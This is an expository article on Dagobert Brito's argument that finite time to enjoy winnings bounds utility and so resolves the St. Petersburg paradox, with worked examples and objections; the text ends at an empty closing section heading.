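# Brito's time-allocation resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox

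## The St. Petersburg game and bounded utility

The St. Petersburg paradox, a problem in the theory of rational choice, concerns a coin-tossing game whose expected winnings are infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Mathematicians have discussed it since 1713, and it gave rise to the idea of utility that economists still use to describe choice under risk. Some answers to the paradox assume that utility has an upper bound, so past some level even a much larger prize does the player little more good. In 1975 the economist Dagobert L. Brito, drawing on Gary Becker's theory of the allocation of time, proposed that this bound exists because a player has only finite time in which to use the winnings.

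### The game and its origin

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n$ dollars: 2 dollars for heads straight away, 4 dollars for a tail and then a head, 8 dollars for two tails and then a head. The chance that the first head comes on toss $n$ is $1/2^n$. To find the expected winnings, one multiplies each prize by its probability and adds up the results:

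$$\left(2\times\tfrac12\right)+\left(4\times\tfrac14\right)+\left(8\times\tfrac18\right)+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

Each possible length of the game adds exactly one dollar to the expected payoff, because the prizes double as fast as the probabilities halve. The game has no maximum length, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet every prize is finite, and most games pay little. Half pay 2 dollars, and three quarters pay 4 dollars or less.

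Anyone who accepts every gamble whose expected winnings exceed its price should therefore pay any price for this one. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed in 1980 that few people would pay even 25 dollars, and the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that his estimate is widely shared. A player who paid 25 dollars would lose money in fifteen games out of sixteen, because winning more than 16 dollars takes at least four tails in a row.

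People actually bid even less. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) asked 220 people what they would pay for a version with prizes half as large, starting at one dollar. The median answer was 1.50 dollars, and the median bid among twenty students who bid real money was 1.75 dollars. Bids rose roughly in proportion to the smallest prize, so the same people would presumably have offered around 3 dollars for the game with prizes of $2^n$.

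The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in a letter of 9 September 1713, which Richard Pulskamp translates in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version, the player throws a die until a six comes up, and the prize doubles with each throw. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the coin game and an answer to it in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. The game takes its name from the St. Petersburg academy, which published the paper in its proceedings.

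### Expected utility and the logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli's answer to the paradox begins with a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet he would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Since the ticket is the same for both, Bernoulli concluded that a person should value a prize by its utility, meaning the good it does for someone in his circumstances. Under his rule, a person compares gambles by their expected utility rather than expected money. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

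To apply the rule, we must specify how utility depends on money. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth $x$ grows by $dx$, utility grows by $b\,dx/x$ for some constant $b$, and adding up these increments gives a utility that is logarithmic in wealth. Doubling one's wealth then adds the same amount of utility whether one starts with 2 dollars or 2 million.

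Suppose the player has no other wealth, and take logarithms to base 10. A prize of $2^n$ dollars has utility $\log_{10} 2^n$, which is $n$ times $\log_{10} 2$, or about $0.301n$. The expected utility of the game is

$$\log_{10}2\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{8}+\frac{4}{16}+\cdots\right)=2\log_{10}2=\log_{10}4\approx 0.602.$$

The series in brackets is the average number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, which is 2. A sure 4 dollars has the same utility, so the game is worth 4 dollars to this player. Bernoulli used prizes half as large and got exactly 2 ducats. He found that the value rises with wealth, to about 3 ducats for a player who owns 10 and about 6 for one who owns 1,000. In 1728, Cramer had used a square root instead of the logarithm and got just under 3 ducats.

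These are believable prices. They depend, however, on the particular prizes.

### Menger's construction

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed how to make the expected utility infinite again by choosing the utilities first and working out the prizes from them. If heads on toss $n$ brings a utility of $2^n$, utility doubles as probability halves, and the sum diverges as it did in the original game. With logarithmic utility to base 10, a utility of $2^n$ requires a prize of $10^{2^n}$ dollars. The player therefore wins 100 dollars for heads on the first toss, 10,000 dollars on the second and 100 million dollars on the third.

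| First head on toss | Probability | Original prize (dollars) | Expected utility it adds | New prize (dollars) | Expected utility it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.151 | $10^{2}$ | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.151 | $10^{4}$ | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 0.113 | $10^{8}$ | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.075 | $10^{16}$ | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 0.047 | $10^{32}$ | 1 |

Each possible length of the game now adds one unit to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) gives Menger's own prizes as $We^{2^n}-W$, using natural logarithms, where $W$ is the wealth the player already has. These prizes lead to the same result.

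In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow stated the problem for any utility function that increases indefinitely with money, not just the logarithm. With such a function, for every $n$ some sum $x_n$ has utility $2^n$, so a game that pays $x_n$ when the first heads comes on toss $n$ has infinite expected utility. How quickly the function flattens out affects only how fast the prizes must grow.

Arrow then inferred that the player would pay any finite price for a ticket. Peters objects that logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero. In Bernoulli's calculation, a player who spends his whole fortune on a ticket loses infinite utility at the moment of purchase, so he would refuse to pay that much. Peters concludes that Menger had no grounds for ruling out unbounded utility.

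Peters is right about the price. But someone who already holds a ticket pays nothing to keep it, and with logarithmic utility the holder of Menger's ticket would turn down every finite sum offered for it, which is just as absurd. Daniel had already described the puzzle from the seller's side in 1738, when he reported Nicolaus's remark that any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats. Peters's objection also depends on a utility function with no lower bound. Under Cramer's square-root function, zero wealth has zero utility and prizes of $4^n$ dollars make the expected utility infinite, so the player would give up everything he owns for a ticket. Menger's construction survives the objection, though the claim that the player would pay "any price" needs the qualification.

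### What a bound does

Utility is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed finite number, whatever the outcome. Suppose the utility $U$ of every prize lies between 0 and $B$. Then for any list of prizes $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ at all,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}U(x_n)\;\le\; B\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\cdots\right)=B.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the expected utility is an average of numbers no greater than $B$ and cannot exceed $B$. Menger's recipe fails because it needs a prize with utility $2^n$, and no such prize exists once $2^n$ is larger than $B$.

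Cramer had worked out a case of bounded utility in 1728. He supposed that any sum above $2^{24}$ coins, about 16.8 million, would give him no more pleasure than $2^{24}$ coins, and that below this point utility equals money. In his version of the game, with prizes starting at one coin, the value drops from infinity to 13 coins. With prizes of $2^n$ dollars and the same cap, games of 1 to 24 tosses add a dollar each and all longer games together add one more, which makes 25 dollars, Hacking's figure. A cap at $2^m$ dollars gives a value of $m+1$ dollars, so a cap a thousand times higher adds only about 10 dollars.

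A cap of this kind looks crude, and Cramer acknowledged that 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times more. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly objects that there seems to be no point at which another dollar adds nothing. But utility can be bounded without such a point. Take $U(x)=Bx/(x+c)$, where $c$ is a fixed sum of money. A prize of $c$ dollars brings half of $B$, and a prize of $9c$ dollars brings nine tenths of it. Every further dollar adds some utility, but the total never reaches $B$.

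Nicolaus raised a different objection, writing back to Cramer that people turn down the game at 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, and that the pleasures of enormous wealth play no part in their decision. The bids that Hayden and Platt collected suggest he was right about people's motives. When they cut the game off after a set number of tosses, from three up to fifteen, its expected value ranged from 2.50 to 8.50 dollars, but the median bids stayed at 1.50 or 2 dollars. The bidders paid so little attention to the large prizes that the diminishing pleasure of wealth is not why they refused to pay more. Cramer replied that he had never claimed to guess other people's motives. He wanted a reason that would persuade him that he ought not to pay an infinite price, and a bound on utility should be judged by that standard.

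### Three claims about utility

Discussions of the paradox often run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that extra money brings less and less utility, or diminishing marginal utility. Bernoulli's logarithm and Cramer's square root both have this property, but Menger's construction produces a game with infinite expected utility under either one. Shrinking additions can still have an infinite total. The series $1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\cdots$ grows without limit, whereas $1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\cdots$ never exceeds 2. Utility is bounded only if the additions shrink fast enough, and the fact that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man does not establish how fast they shrink.

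A stronger claim is that the utility of money is bounded. If so, no schedule of money prizes, however steep, yields infinite expected utility. But this claim doesn't cover prizes other than money. The philosopher Paul Weirich, following Menger, described a game that pays $2^n$ units of utility directly, in whatever form provides them, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats a game of this kind as the standard modern one. The economist Robert Aumann similarly suggested in 1977 that the prize might be an open-ended activity that involves no purchase, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain.

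To exclude those games as well, one has to hold that utility from any source is bounded, so that no outcome has utility above $B$. Nobody could then keep a promise of $2^n$ units for heads on toss $n$ when $n$ is large. Such a general bound is much harder to believe. As the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it, a person who is sick of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart. Even if people tire of each good, it doesn't follow that their capacity for enjoyment as a whole runs out. An argument that starts from what money can buy applies first to the utility of money. It applies to utility in general only if its premises also cover cases like the monastery and the mountain.

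### The missing reason

Many economists have accepted a bound on utility. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, describe a bound on utility or on the number of tosses as the most favoured explanation to date. The argument for bounded utility is weaker than this popularity suggests. Arrow wrote in 1970 that the utility function should be bounded because "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the paradox. That is a reason to assume a bound, but not to think that utility actually has one, and it would equally support any other change that removes the infinity, such as ignoring very small probabilities or giving up the rule of maximising expected utility.

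Some theorists derive the bound from axioms about rational preference. They rely on continuity, the axiom that if $B$ is better than $A$ and worse than $C$, then some mixture of chances of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Let $A$ be 1 dollar, $B$ be 2 dollars and $C$ be a gamble with infinite expected utility. Any chance of $C$ above zero makes the mixture better than 2 dollars, and a chance of zero makes it worse. Someone who accepts continuity for all gambles must therefore deny that any gamble has infinite expected utility, and Menger's construction then implies that utility is bounded. But as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person facing the St. Petersburg game may take it as a reason to reject continuity rather than accept the bound.

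Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, calls the proposed solutions disguised attempts to supply the "missing behavioral justification" for bounded utility. Cramer offered part of one when he wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, but he did not explain why the uses should run out. Muller and Marwala cite Brito's 1975 paper, along with Aumann's and a 1988 paper by Tyler Cowen and Jack High, for the suggestion that time sets the limit, because even an infinite reward would bring only finite utility within a single life. The question for Brito's argument is whether the shortage of time is a reason, independent of the St. Petersburg game, to believe that utility is bounded.

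## Brito's argument from scarce time

Brito used a theory that Gary Becker developed at Columbia University to explain how households divide up their time. In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), Becker objected that economists treated the price of a theatre ticket as the whole cost of a night at the theatre, although the evening also takes up hours that the playgoer could have spent earning. He applied the theory to working hours, commuting, family size and queues. Ten years later, Brito applied it to the coin game in a four-page paper, *Becker's theory of the allocation of time and the St. Petersburg Paradox* (1975). If Becker's theory implies that the utility of money is bounded, the bound follows from assumptions that Becker made for reasons unrelated to gambling, so nobody has to adopt it just to escape the paradox.

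### Becker's model

In the standard account of the time, a household gets utility directly from the goods it buys. Becker put a step in between. A household combines goods with its own time to produce what he called commodities, which are the things it finally enjoys. Seeing a play is a commodity that takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time. Sleeping takes a bed, a house and, Becker added with a question mark, pills. In symbols,

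$$U=U(Z_1,\ldots,Z_m),\qquad Z_i=f_i(x_i,T_i),$$

where $Z_i$ is the amount of commodity $i$, and $x_i$ and $T_i$ are the goods and the time that go into it.

The household faces a budget constraint and a time constraint:

$$\sum_i p_i x_i=M+wT_w,\qquad \sum_i T_i=T-T_w.$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of the goods, $w$ is the hourly wage, $T_w$ is the time spent at work and $T$ is the total time available. $M$ is money the household has without working for it, which for a gambler includes the winnings. For most of the paper, Becker also assumes that each unit of commodity $i$ takes fixed amounts of goods, $b_i$, and time, $t_i$.

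He then merges the two constraints. A person can turn time into goods by working an hour more and enjoying an hour less, so there is really only one budget:

$$\sum_i (p_i b_i+w t_i)Z_i=M+wT.$$

Each commodity now has a full price, which is the cost of its goods plus the wages the household gives up to enjoy it.

This works well for people who earn a living, but it goes wrong for the winner of a huge jackpot. Suppose someone has 300,000 hours to live, could earn 20 dollars an hour, and has only one pastime, which uses 100 dollars of goods an hour. If he wins a billion dollars, the merged constraint allows him about 8.4 million hours of his pastime. The sums balance only because $T_w$ is now minus 8.1 million hours, which amounts to buying extra life at 20 dollars an hour. Sanson (2007) points out in *DeSerpa's Time Allocation Model* that people can sell their own time but cannot buy more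 of it. A rich man can hire other people to free his hours for things he likes better, but this does not give him more hours.

In a footnote, Becker stated the condition that the time spent on commodities cannot exceed the time available. He assumed for simplicity that households never reach that limit, and remarked that it would not be difficult to include. The simplification is harmless for ordinary incomes, but an argument about infinite winnings needs the condition.

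### From finite time to bounded utility

Once a winner is rich enough to stop working, $T_w$ is zero and the two constraints come apart again. A reconstruction of the argument from Becker's equations, which may differ in detail from Brito's own, needs three premises:

1. Life is finite, so the player has only $T$ hours in which to enjoy anything.
2. Each unit of commodity $i$ takes at least $t_i$ hours of the player's own time, and $t_i$ is greater than zero.
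3. Only the player's own consumption matters, so utility depends on the amounts $Z_1,\ldots,Z_m$ and on nothing else.

The second premise is weaker than Becker's assumption of fixed proportions. It requires only that dinner take some time, so a person can linger over it. As Sanson explains, the economist Allan DeSerpa's rival model of 1971 also lets people spend more time on an activity than it requires.

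If each unit takes at least $t_i$ hours, then $Z_i$ units take at least $t_iZ_i$ hours, and the total has to fit into a life:

$$t_1Z_1+t_2Z_2+\cdots+t_mZ_m\le T.$$

So nobody can enjoy more than $T/t_i$ units of commodity $i$. A person with 300,000 hours can see at most 100,000 three-hour plays, and only by doing nothing else. This limit does not depend on prices or winnings, so even a very large prize cannot raise it.

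Let $V(M)$, the utility of winnings, be the highest utility that the player can reach with $M$ dollars and $T$ hours. When $M$ is small, the player runs out of money before running out of time. As $M$ grows, the player can afford better combinations of commodities, and eventually the best combination that fits into $T$ hours. (A best one exists if the list of commodities is finite and utility varies continuously with the amounts.) Call its utility $\bar V$ and its cost $M^*$. Beyond $M^*$ dollars, more money buys more goods, but the player has no time to enjoy anything better, so $V(M)$ stays at $\bar V$. The utility of winnings is therefore bounded, and the expected utility of the game cannot exceed $\bar V$, whatever the prizes, which rules out Menger's construction.

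The proof depends on all three premises. If life were endless, the time inequality would have no $T$ on its right-hand side. If some commodity took no time, the player could enjoy more and more of it as the winnings grew. If the player cared about what the heirs received, $V(M)$ could keep rising even after the player had filled every hour.

The result is a hard upper limit of the kind Cramer had proposed. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon believed in a similar limit. In a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he wrote that the discoverer of a mountain of gold would be no richer than someone who found a single cubic fathom of it. Buffon distinguished the income that maintains a person's accustomed way of life from superfluous income, which can bring new pleasures but brings fewer of them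 as it grows. Someone with larger appetites could deny this observation about how people feel, but the time inequality holds however large a person's appetites are.

### A worked example

Suppose the player has 300,000 waking hours left, or about 50 years. Each hour of enjoyment uses up 100 dollars of goods, and utility is proportional to the number of hours enjoyed. Then

$$V(M)=\min\left(\frac{M}{100},\;300{,}000\right),$$

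and winnings above 30 million dollars add nothing. Heads on the first toss pays 2 dollars, which is enough for 72 seconds of enjoyment. Heads on toss 24 pays about 16.8 million dollars and fills some 168,000 hours. Heads on toss 25 pays about 33.6 million, which is already more than the player can use.

To value the game in dollars, count every prize above 30 million as 30 million. Games of 1 to 24 tosses add one dollar each, just as in the original calculation. All longer games together have a probability of $1/2^{24}$, and they add

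$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{2^{24}}\approx 1.79\text{ dollars}.$$

The game is therefore worth about 25.79 dollars, or fifteen and a half minutes of enjoyment. The general proof shows only that it is worth no more than 300,000 hours. The actual value is much lower because prizes large enough to take a lifetime to enjoy are so rare. In Menger's construction for logarithmic utility, the prizes grow much faster, but the same player should still value the game at a finite amount, about 7.5 million dollars.

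The figure of 100 dollars an hour is a guess, but the answer hardly depends on it:

| Goods used per hour (dollars) | Winnings beyond which nothing is gained (dollars) | Value of the game (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 million | 25.79 |
| 200 | 60 million | 26.79 |
| 1,000 | 300 million | 29.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 billion | 39.09 |

Doubling either the hourly cost or the player's remaining life adds one dollar to the game's value, because it lets one more prize count in full. Even someone who could use up a million dollars of goods in every waking hour for 50 years should not pay 40 dollars for the game.

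These values ignore the player's other wealth. A player who already owned 10 million dollars could use only another 20 million, and the game would be worth 25.19 dollars. To someone who already owned 30 million, it would be worth nothing. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, by contrast, the game's value rises with wealth.

Real pastimes differ in cost, so $V(M)$ starts to rise more slowly before it levels off. Suppose the player can choose between a pastime that costs 10 dollars an hour and one that costs 1,000 dollars an hour and is twice as enjoyable. With up to 3 million dollars, the player does best to spend everything on the cheap pastime. Beyond that, the cheap pastime fills all the available hours, and the player can gain only by switching hours to the expensive one, at an extra 990 dollars each. At 300 million dollars, the player has switched every hour and utility stops rising.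 So Becker's model can yield diminishing marginal utility as well as a bound. Adding the expensive pastime doubles the player's maximum utility but raises the value of the game by only 7 cents, from 22.43 to 22.50 dollars.

### Time to spend and time to play

A finite life also limits how many times anyone can toss a coin. This limit on playing time is easy to confuse with the limit on consumption time, which restricts how much of the winnings a player can enjoy.

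Writers on the paradox have long known that playing time is limited. According to Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Buffon calculated that $2^{24}$ tosses would take 56 years of playing six hours a day, or about one toss every 26 seconds. David Durand in 1957 and Warren Weaver in 1963 also mentioned the limited time for play. Hayden and Platt group the argument with similar ones, such as the objection that no casino has enough money to pay the largest prizes, and they find arguments of this kind in Poisson, Catalan and other mathematicians.

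Cramer's cap on useful winnings was, by coincidence, also $2^{24}$, and it reduced the value of the game to 25 dollars. Capping the number of tosses at $2^{24}$ leaves the game worth 16.8 million dollars if an unfinished game pays nothing, because each possible length still adds a full dollar. A player who tossed once a second, day and night for 50 years, could make about 1.58 billion tosses, which would raise the value to about 1.58 billion dollars.

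That is finite, but it cannot explain why people bid only a few dollars. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same objection to all such limits, whether set by the players' lifespans, the survival of humanity or the eventual explosion of the sun. In practice the playing-time limit almost never matters, because at one toss a second the chance that a game lasts longer than half a minute is about one in a billion.

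Changing how the game is played removes the limit. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replaces the series of tosses with a single random number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, like tails or heads on a fair coin. If the first 1 is in the $n$th place, the player gets the prize for first landing heads on toss $n$, so a number that begins 0.001 pays 8 dollars. The probability that the first 1 is in the $n$th place is $1/2^n$, the same as in the original game, but the draw is over at once. Varma suggests deriving the number from the moment at which an unstable atomic nucleus decays. A real instrument could measure that moment only to a certain number of digits, which would cap the game again, but this cap would not depend on how long anyone lives. Varma sets aside both such physical constraints and the finite number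 of tosses in a lifetime as uninteresting.

Neugebauer had already proposed a single draw in 2010. He added that, as a last resort, the player could stop tossing after winning more money than he could spend in his life. He thus assumed that such a sum exists, which is close to what the consumption-time limit is supposed to establish. In the 300,000-hour example, the player would know after 24 tails in a row that the prize was more than he could use.

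The single draw does not change the limit on consumption time. A player who learns the result instantly still needs time to enjoy the money, and with 300,000 hours at 100 dollars each, the game is still worth 25.79 dollars.

Varma was arguing against a third use of time, which has a similar name. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters replaces the average over all possible outcomes with an average over time, and asks how fast a player's wealth would grow if he kept taking the gamble. Varma notes that this leads to the same price as Bernoulli's logarithm. Peters's method does not depend on how long anyone lives, and it puts no bound on utility.

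There is good evidence that Brito relied on the consumption-time limit. Neugebauer states in a footnote that Brito "used time scarcity to justify a bounded utility function". A limit on tosses could not justify one, because it shortens the list of prizes without changing the utility of each prize. Muller and Marwala also describe Brito's argument as one about utility, and Becker's theory, which Brito names in his title, concerns the time people need to enjoy what they buy. Neugebauer is less specific in his main text, where he lists Brito with Buffon, Durand and Weaver as pointing to the lack of time. On its own, that could suggest that Brito was worried about the time needed to toss the coin.

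People sometimes also credit Brito with a different explanation, that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Neugebauer discusses this idea at length and attributes it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, d'Alembert, Buffon and several later writers, but not to Brito. The argument from time does not depend on this idea. In the 300,000-hour example, every game of more than 24 tosses keeps its exact probability, and the player values the chance of all of them together at 1.79 dollars.

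## Whether finite time makes utility bounded

Tyler Cowen and Jack High examined Brito's argument in *Theory and Decision* in 1988. Some later writers, including Muller and Marwala, cite Cowen and High as if they agreed with it, but according to Neugebauer, they rejected Brito's justification. They changed the game so that each tail gives the player one more minute to live as well as a larger sum of money.

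Neugebauer reports nothing else about their paper. The calculations of what the extra minutes are worth are a reconstruction. The other objections to Brito, about better hours, heirs and satisfactions that take no time, come from elsewhere.

### Extra life as a prize

Brito's bound holds only if the number of hours, $T$, is fixed. In Cowen and High's game, the player's remaining time grows with every tail, and it has no maximum because a run of tails can have any length. Neugebauer concludes that the extra minutes remove any time constraint.

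The extra minutes remove the fixed limit but hardly change what the game is worth. A game contains one tail on average, so the player gains an average of one minute of life. If no minute can bring more than $c$ units of utility, and the player starts with $T$ minutes, the expected utility cannot exceed $c(T+1)$. For the player with 300,000 hours left, who spends 100 dollars an hour, the extra minutes help only after at least 24 tails. They add about 0.0000025 dollars to the game's value of 25.79 dollars.

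A steeper schedule makes the expected utility infinite. Suppose heads on toss $n$ pays $2^n$ dollars and $2^n$ minutes of life, which is about two years for toss 20 and about 2,000 years for toss 30. At 100 dollars an hour, $2^n$ dollars pay for $36\times2^n$ seconds of enjoyment, and the added minutes always give the player time for all of it. Each possible length of the game adds 36 seconds of expected enjoyment, so the total is infinite, although no hour is better than any other. This is Menger's construction with life as part of the prize.

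A defender of Brito can reply that nobody can hand out thousands of years of life, but nobody can hand out $2^{60}$ dollars either. If impossible prizes don't count, the original game was never a paradox that needed the argument from time to resolve it.

A better reply is that Brito's claim concerns money. As long as $T$ is fixed, the utility of winnings, $V(M)$, stays bounded, whatever happens in a game that pays in years. This is correct, but it doesn't solve the game that pays in years. A defender could add that people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an endless life of equally good years is worth about as much as 34 undiscounted years, so even unlimited life would have bounded utility. But the bound would then come from impatience, and someone who cared equally about every year of life would have no reason to accept it.

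Ordinary lives have no fixed length either. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an insurance policy that pays 100 dollars for every birthday a person has reached, with no upper age limit. The policy still has a finite expected value because extreme ages are so unlikely. Brito's argument similarly works without a maximum age, provided that life expectancy is finite, winnings cannot raise it without limit, and there is a limit to the utility an hour can bring.

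### How good an hour can be

A finite life does not make utility bounded unless there is also a limit on the utility of each hour. Suppose a person's utility is the sum of the utilities of the hours they live. If they live $T$ hours and no hour can have utility greater than $c$, the total is at most $cT$. If an hour's utility has no upper limit, a single hour can be enough to exceed any given total.

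The derivation from Becker's model contains such a ceiling because it assumes a finite list of commodities, so a rich enough player already enjoys the best combination that money can buy. If the list never ends, utility can be unbounded. For example, the first pastime might cost 10 dollars an hour, and each later one might cost ten times as much as the one before and be twice as enjoyable. All three premises still hold: an hour of any pastime takes an hour, the player has only 300,000 hours, and only the player's own consumption matters.

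The paradox then returns if heads on toss $n$ pays enough to spend all 300,000 hours on pastime $n$. The prize is 3 million dollars for the first toss, 30 million for the second, 300 million for the third, and so on. Utility doubles each time the probability halves, so the expected utility is infinite.

The natural defence is that no such list exists, because human attention and sensation are limited. A person can follow only one conversation at a time, and a meal can taste only so good. A more careful version is that if a finite brain can produce only finitely many distinguishable experiences in an hour, one of them must be the best, and no amount of money can buy a better one. This is a good argument for a ceiling, but it works only if the value of an hour depends entirely on what the person experiences. It also relies on a claim about physiology that is not part of Becker's theory.

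Critics answer that more money may always buy better ways to spend the same hours. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the very rich always seem to find new interests. In another version of his survey, Neugebauer makes a similar point about power, arguing that people would surely rather govern the whole universe than all of it except the earth. Both observations suggest that more is always better, but utility can keep rising without exceeding a bound.

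Angry Bear's *The Limits of Human Joy and Sorrow*, a post on an economics blog, treats the St. Petersburg paradox as proof that human joy is bounded, because people capable of unbounded joy would accept gambles that nobody accepts. Even if that inference is sound, it would be circular for Brito to rely on it, since Brito needs a reason for bounded utility that doesn't depend on the paradox.

Brito's argument reduces the question of whether the utility of a lifetime is bounded to whether the utility of an hour is. That is some progress, since it is easier to believe that an hour has a best possible use than that a whole life does. But the fact that life is finite is no reason to think the utility of an hour is bounded.

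### Goods in place of time

Becker's general model also allows households to substitute goods for time, and this can remove the bound even when there is only one commodity. Suppose that

$$Z=\sqrt{xT},$$

where $x$ is the quantity of goods, at one dollar each, and $T$ is the player's time. Set $T$ at 1, to stand for a whole lifetime, and let utility equal $Z$. Time is indispensable here, because a player with no time enjoys nothing, however rich. Yet utility is $\sqrt{x}$, which grows without limit as the player buys more goods.

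In the original game, heads on toss $n$ pays $2^n$ dollars and brings a utility of $\sqrt{2^n}$. The expected utility is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sqrt{2^n}}{2^n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac12+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}+\cdots=1+\sqrt2\approx2.41.$$

A sure sum of $2.41^2$, or about 5.83 dollars, brings the same utility, so the game is worth that much. But this is Cramer's square-root utility function, so prizes of $4^n$ dollars make the expected utility infinite again. Seidl (2013) notes more generally in *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300* that suitable transformations of the winnings or their utilities can either solve the paradox or restore it.

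This example breaks the second premise of the argument, that each unit of a commodity takes at least some fixed amount of time. Every unit does take time, but the amount shrinks towards zero as the player spends more. Compare another formula, $Z=xT/(x+T)$, which also lets goods replace some time:

| Dollars spent | Units enjoyed if $Z=\sqrt{xT}$ | Lifetimes per unit | Units enjoyed if $Z=xT/(x+T)$ | Lifetimes per unit |
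|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 |

Under the second formula, utility rises with every dollar but never reaches 1, because enjoying a whole unit always takes more than one lifetime. The original game is worth about 3.25 dollars, and raising the prizes to $4^n$ dollars increases its value only to about 7.55 dollars. Finite time can therefore produce a smooth curve that flattens out, instead of the hard cap that follows from a finite list of pastimes, if goods are a poor enough substitute for time.

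Brito's defender can argue that money can save only a limited amount of time. It saves time on cooking, travel and queues, but once the player has handed over every chore, there is no more time to save, and hearing a sonata at double speed doesn't double the enjoyment. This argument is convincing if $Z$ counts only the number of sonatas heard. If $Z$ also measures how good each one is, then $\sqrt{xT}$ might describe better concerts instead of faster ones, and the defender again has to assume that the value of an hour is bounded.

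### Heirs and gifts

A player who has filled every hour can still give money away. Neugebauer uses this point against Cramer's cap, arguing that even someone with no use for a larger prize would take double the money for the sake of his children and their descendants. The objection applies equally to Brito, whose argument requires that only the player's own consumption matters.

But the heirs have limited time too. Suppose the player has two children and cares about their enjoyment as much as his own. Each child has 300,000 hours to live, the same tastes as the player and no other money. The family can use 90 million dollars instead of 30 million, and the value of the game rises from 25.79 to 27.34 dollars. If he cared equally about eight billion such people, the game would still be worth only 58.67 dollars. So a defender can drop the assumption that the player is selfish and keep the bound,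 as long as the number of people who might benefit is limited.

The drawback of this answer is that the bound now depends on how many people will ever live. A trust could in principle support new generations forever. If there is no limit to the number of people it could help, and each one's enjoyment counts equally, even the original prizes of $2^n$ dollars have infinite expected utility, despite the player's short life.

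The defender might say instead that giving benefits the player only through a pleasant feeling, which takes up his own limited time. That may be true of some donors, but it does not fit a parent who wants the children to be well off after the parent's death, when the parent can no longer enjoy the feeling.

One could also say that concern for others levels off as the total benefit grows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, identifies a serious problem with bounding utility this way. If the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, a decision theory with bounded utility implies that one should sometimes choose a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some people.

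An example constructed for this report shows how this can happen. Suppose the utility of a total welfare $W$ is $W/(W+10)$, and a gamble's value for a person is that person's expected welfare. The first gamble gives two people 10 units of welfare each on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives 9 units to one person on heads and 9 units to the other on tails. The second gamble lowers each person's expected welfare from 5 to 4.5, but it guarantees a total of 9, so expected utility rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The theory therefore ranks the second gamble higher even though it is worse for both people. A defender who limits the number of beneficiaries and simply adds up their welfare avoids this problem.

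### Satisfactions that take no time

Some people want things they do not need time to enjoy. A miser wants to own a fortune, and a patron wants a hospital to exist. In Becker's terms, $t_i$ is zero for such a commodity. If a miser's utility equals the amount of money he owns, the original game has infinite expected utility for him, however soon he will die.

The defender can answer that the miser enjoys his fortune only while he is thinking about it, but this answer works only if there is a limit to how good an hour can be. The miser can think about his fortune over dinner, and the pleasure makes that hour better without taking time from the meal, whereas pastimes in Becker's model compete for time.

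Status is easier to deal with, because if the miser's real aim is to be richer than everyone else, he can achieve it with a finite sum and cannot then rank any higher. The patron, however, may want as many hospitals as possible, including some that will open after her death, and she need not expect to feel anything when they do.

To exclude her case, the defender has to claim that only experiences contribute to utility. This would preserve the link between utility and time, but it is a substantial claim about what is good for people. Expected utility theory does not require it, because the theory allows a person to prefer one outcome to another for any reason. If a player's preferences extend beyond experience, a limited number of hours does not by itself limit how much good the winnings can do.

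## Whether bounded utility resolves the paradox

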